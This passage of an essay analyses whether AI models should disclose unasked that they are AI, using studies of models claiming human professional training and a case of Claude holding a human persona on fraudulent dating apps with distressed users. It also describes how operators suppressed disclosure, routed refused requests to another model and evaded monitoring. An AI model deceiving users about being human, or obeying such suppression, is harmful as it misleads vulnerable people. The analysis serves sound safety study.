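Far less research covers whether models say they are AI without being asked. The closest study, Alex Diep's *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025), collected 19,200 responses from 16 models that anyone can download. The models played professionals and answered questions about their expertise, such as how they had acquired their knowledge. Nobody asked them whether they were human, but they could not answer honestly without saying they were AI. Models that readily acknowledged being AI under neutral instructions did so much less often in a professional role,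 and some described going through medical school and surgical training. Models of similar size differed considerably, so developers cannot expect to solve the problem just by making models bigger.

### What Claude did on the dating apps

On the fake dating apps of 2026, Claude kept to its persona with real users, even in the few exchanges where Anthropic found that Claude had identified the harm in the reasoning it writes before a reply. The apps' users presumably never saw this reasoning. Some of those users had described a serious illness or acute distress.

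Anthropic points out that the instructions resembled those for an ordinary companion app. This is a reasonable explanation for most of the messages, but a weaker one for the exchanges in which Claude's reasoning had already identified harm. Someone in acute distress may be in danger whether or not they know they are writing to software, so Claude did not need to uncover the fraud before dropping the persona and offering help.

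Anthropic published neither the number of conversations it sampled nor the reasoning itself, so it is unclear how often this happened. The model may have detected only that a user was in trouble, and not that the user took the persona for a person. A model trained to detect one could still miss the other. The studio used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, so the case also doesn't show how the company's newer Fable models would behave.

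### The case for speaking unasked

A model that discloses only when asked will not tell most of the people who are deceived. For *RealityTest*, participants read or heard the end of an invented conversation and then gave the next thing they would say to find out whether the partner was an AI. They asked directly in only 30.9% of their responses. They asked about the partner's life in another 18.0%, set a task such as a video call in 10.7%, and tried a trick known to confuse chatbots in 3.2%. The remaining 37.3% contained no clear test, partly because some participants had not followed the instructions. All the participants knew they were supposed to find out, whereas Graham was not trying to.

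In the dating scenarios, people less often asked directly whether they were talking to an AI and more often set a task as a test, probably because the direct question could insult a real match. A model that disclosed it was an AI only when asked directly would not have done so when Graham requested a video call.

Gausen and colleagues, who favour disclosure on request, concede that it cannot directly help people who never think to ask, such as a parent who hears a child's cloned voice on the phone and a demand for ransom. They argue that the rule still makes deception harder, because a scammer must either risk the victim asking or work to stop the AI from answering truthfully. At present, a scammer can do the latter by adding one sentence to the AI's instructions, so the deterrent will be weak until developers make disclosure much harder to switch off.

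The model may also be the only party able to tell the user in time. The operator profits from the user not knowing, the app store does not read the messages, and the developer may discover the scheme months later without knowing who the users are. The model, however, is processing Graham's message as he begins to describe his wife's illness. A passer-by who sees a driver heading for a collapsed bridge should shout a warning, even though the driver has not asked about the road. The model has more reason to speak than the passer-by does, because its own messages led Graham to his mistake.

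The duty can belong to developers, who choose what their models do when a user seems to be mistaken, so this argument does not require software to have moral duties. OpenAI already has a default rule against lies of omission. If withholding an important fact counts as lying, a model that has good reason to think a user takes it for a person should say that it is an AI without being asked.

### What the model cannot see

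The model may have no good reason to think that a user believes it is human. Someone who enjoys romantic role-play with a companion they know is an AI can write exactly what Graham wrote, including that they can't wait to meet. Gausen and colleagues argue that repeated or volunteered disclosures would spoil such experiences, and that users who want to check can always ask. They separate what a system is from the role it plays, so a model may answer yes when a user asks whether it is their girlfriend, but not when the user asks whether it is human. This rule is workable for answering questions, but it doesn't cover whether a model should disclose that it is an AI unasked.

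The model also can't see the user's screen, and the text it receives can be the same whether or not the screen shows a notice. Since developers' rules require a notice, a model might reasonably assume that one exists, but on the dating apps that would have been false. An operator could state in its instructions that users have received a notice, but a dishonest operator would state this too.

A model still has some clues to whether a user is deceived or playing along. The operator of an honest companion app has little reason to tell its characters to hide that they are automated or to invent excuses for avoiding a video call, because users already know that nobody can appear on one. Users also reveal what they believe when they make plans outside the conversation. A person who is playing along may describe a meeting in Paris, but seldom asks which train to take or mentions having told the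 children. Wongbandue, by contrast, was arranging a real journey to a real address. No published test measures how accurately a model can use such clues to tell a deceived user from a willing one.

Fiction is a smaller problem than it seems. A novelist who asks a model to write a love letter from an invented woman knows that a model is writing it, and readers will know that they are reading a novel. But a cautious model might keep interrupting the draft to say that the woman does not exist. A single notice outside the story would be enough, and the novelist would already know what it said.

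Operators can also stop the model's disclosure from reaching the user. Their software receives the model's reply first, so it can delete a sentence that mentions AI or request another reply. Gausen and colleagues therefore overstate the strength of disclosure by the model when they describe it as the one safeguard that an operator cannot remove alone, at least where the operator controls what appears on the screen. An operator can also switch to a model that doesn't disclose, including one that it runs on its own computers. These possibilities limit what unprompted disclosure can achieve, but they aren't reasons against trying it, because it may still work when a company is merely careless and its character has drifted into claiming to be real.

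### How many interruptions are worth it?

These invented numbers illustrate the trade-off. Suppose that in 1,000 chats, 20 users believe their AI partner is a person and 980 know it is an AI. A detector flags 90% of the deceived users, but also wrongly flags 5% of the others. The model then tells 18 deceived users the truth, misses 2, and interrupts 49 people who already knew. Only 27% of its notices go to someone who needed one, even though the detector classifies at least 90% of each group correctly.

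The policy gives 49 needless notices for 18 useful ones, so it does more good than harm if the average useful notice prevents more than about 2.7 times the harm that a needless one causes. Suppose each needless notice causes one point of harm. If the deceived users are exchanging jokes about football and learning the truth would spare each of them only two points, the policy prevents 36 points of harm and causes 49. If they are about to send their savings to a stranger and the truth would spare each of them 100 points, it prevents 1,800 and still causes 49.

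The harm from a needless notice also varies. One sentence slightly annoys most users of declared companions, but it might hurt an isolated person who is using role-play to get through a bad night. If each needless notice lost 10 points and each useful one gained 20, the policy would lose 490 points and gain 360. A model should therefore need less evidence before saying it is an AI when a user is about to travel, pay or reveal something dangerous, and more when the answer matters little.

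The share of deceived users matters just as much. On an app that passes its characters off as people, half the users might be deceived. The same detector would then correctly inform 450 people in 1,000 and needlessly interrupt 25. An operator's instructions may therefore be more informative than anything a user writes, because they can show what kind of service is using the model.

Repeated checks would produce many more false alarms. If the model checked 20 times during each relationship, with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm each time, about 629 of the 980 users who already knew would receive at least one needless notice. The number would probably be lower because real errors would not be fully independent. Even so, a detector that seems accurate on one message could produce an intolerable number of false alarms over nine weeks.

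A notice shown to everyone at the start reaches all 20 deceived users without anyone having to detect them. It also goes to 980 people who don't need it, which is worthwhile if reading it takes almost no effort. Unprompted disclosure by the model is most useful as a backup for people who never saw the notice, didn't believe it, or never received one because the operator left it out.

### Telling, refusing, labelling and watching

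A model that recognises that a user is deceived could also refuse to continue. An operator can delete an admission from a reply and send the rest, but a refusal leaves it with nothing to send. The operator then needs another writer, and finding one may not take long. In an unrelated case from the same report on misuse, Anthropic describes a platform for biologists whose developer automatically sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. A dating app could do the same, and Graham would notice at most a slight change in Tessa's style.

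Refusal also does more damage than disclosure when the model is wrong. In the illustrative example, 49 people would lose a companion mid-conversation instead of reading one unnecessary sentence. For a user in acute distress, silence may be the worst response. It would be better for the model to drop the persona, say that it is an AI, and keep talking while it helps the user reach a person.

Training could make honest answers about being an AI harder to override. Gausen and colleagues suggest rewarding models for these answers, including a duty to disclose in the principles used to train them, and training them to resist instructions designed to suppress disclosure. The aim is to let operators change a model's style or expertise but not whether it discloses. A separate filter could also detect when a user asks whether they are talking to an AI and correct an evasive answer. Gausen and colleagues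 reject a universal password that would force any AI to identify itself, because inexperienced users wouldn't know it, it would favour speakers of one language, and attackers would know which words to train a model to ignore. All these proposals concern users who ask. Training a model to disclose unasked would require examples of deceived users who had not asked, alongside similar examples of users who knew it was an AI and were enjoying the role-play.

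A notice from the platform can reach users before they grow attached and doesn't rely on the model's judgment, but it depends on the honesty of the business that controls the interface. According to Anthropic, the studio's developer documents described an interface component that switched on only while an app store was reviewing the app. A label that a reviewer sees may therefore never appear on a customer's phone, so a store that wanted to be sure would have to check the app later from an ordinary account.

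A single affectionate chat looks like role-play, but the developer can see when thousands of personas follow the same stages, which suggests a business. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* recommends that detection tools follow whole conversations and look for intimacy that grows quickly and then turns to money. This would work better against an app that sells credits than against a syndicate that uses a model for the weeks of friendly chat and a human to pitch the investment, because the developer would never see the syndicate ask for money.

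To find deceived users through monitoring, the developer has to analyse the intimate conversations of a great many people who know their companion is an AI. Monitoring is also easy to evade. According to Anthropic, the studio reached Claude through resellers and a series of throwaway accounts. Banning an account stops the messages from that model, but the user learns nothing from the ban.

Users could also do some of the checking. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* proposes tasks that people still do better than models, such as certain counting or spatial puzzles. These tests will go out of date as models improve, and they help only users who are already suspicious enough to try one. Hidden marks in AI-generated content have a similar weakness, as Gausen and colleagues point out, because people must know a checking tool exists and be able to interpret the result.

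These remedies protect different people. A platform's notice is cheap and suits honest businesses, while monitoring can shut down dishonest ones, but only after some of the harm is done. Only the model can interrupt a dishonest operator's conversation before the user confides or pays, and to do so it would have to disclose that it is an AI even when the operator orders it not to. The case for such a rule is strongest when users sincerely ask, since they clearly want the answer and false alarms are rare. For users who have not asked, the case is strong when they are about to take a serious real-world step and weak during ordinary flirtation.

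### When the model only drafts

When a model helps a man write to his girlfriend, the man is the user, and he knows he is using an AI. His girlfriend isn't in the conversation, so the model could tell her only by putting a notice in the draft, and he would delete the notice. Anthropic bans convincing people that they are interacting with a human when they are not, but the ban doesn't clearly apply here because she is interacting with a human.

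The interests of a woman who receives love letters written with AI still matter. OpenAI's default rule of October 2025 was that models should not mislead third parties, and Anthropic requires disclosure to people outside the conversation in some settings. For example, a client who receives personal legal or medical advice based on an AI's recommendation must be told that AI helped produce it, even if a qualified person has reviewed it. Love letters are not on the list of high-risk uses, although a recipient may rely on them as heavily as a client relies on advice.

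A model drafting text for a man to send his girlfriend usually has too little information to judge whether he should tell her about the help. It can't determine whether he will rewrite the text, whether she already knows, or whether she would care. Suggesting once that he tell her would be reasonable if he asks the model to express feelings he hasn't described, but a lecture with every draft would drive him to another chatbot.

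The judgment is easier when he pastes in her question, "Did you write this yourself?", and asks for a convincing yes. The prompt then shows that she wants the truth and that the requested reply would be a lie about the model's own part in the relationship. The model can decline to write the denial and offer to help him explain why he used AI. Under OpenAI's rule, his explicit instruction could override the default of honesty towards her, though using the reply to mislead her might break the company's usage policies.

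Paid workers on a dating app are a harder case. The model that offered them three replies was also only drafting, and each worker knew it was an AI. But the business was deceiving the recipient, who was a customer, and although a human sent each reply, tapping the screen took little thought. A model given only the latest message and a request for three short replies can't distinguish this work from helping a shy dater. The developer might be able to, because a shy dater doesn't usually answer dozens of strangers a day.
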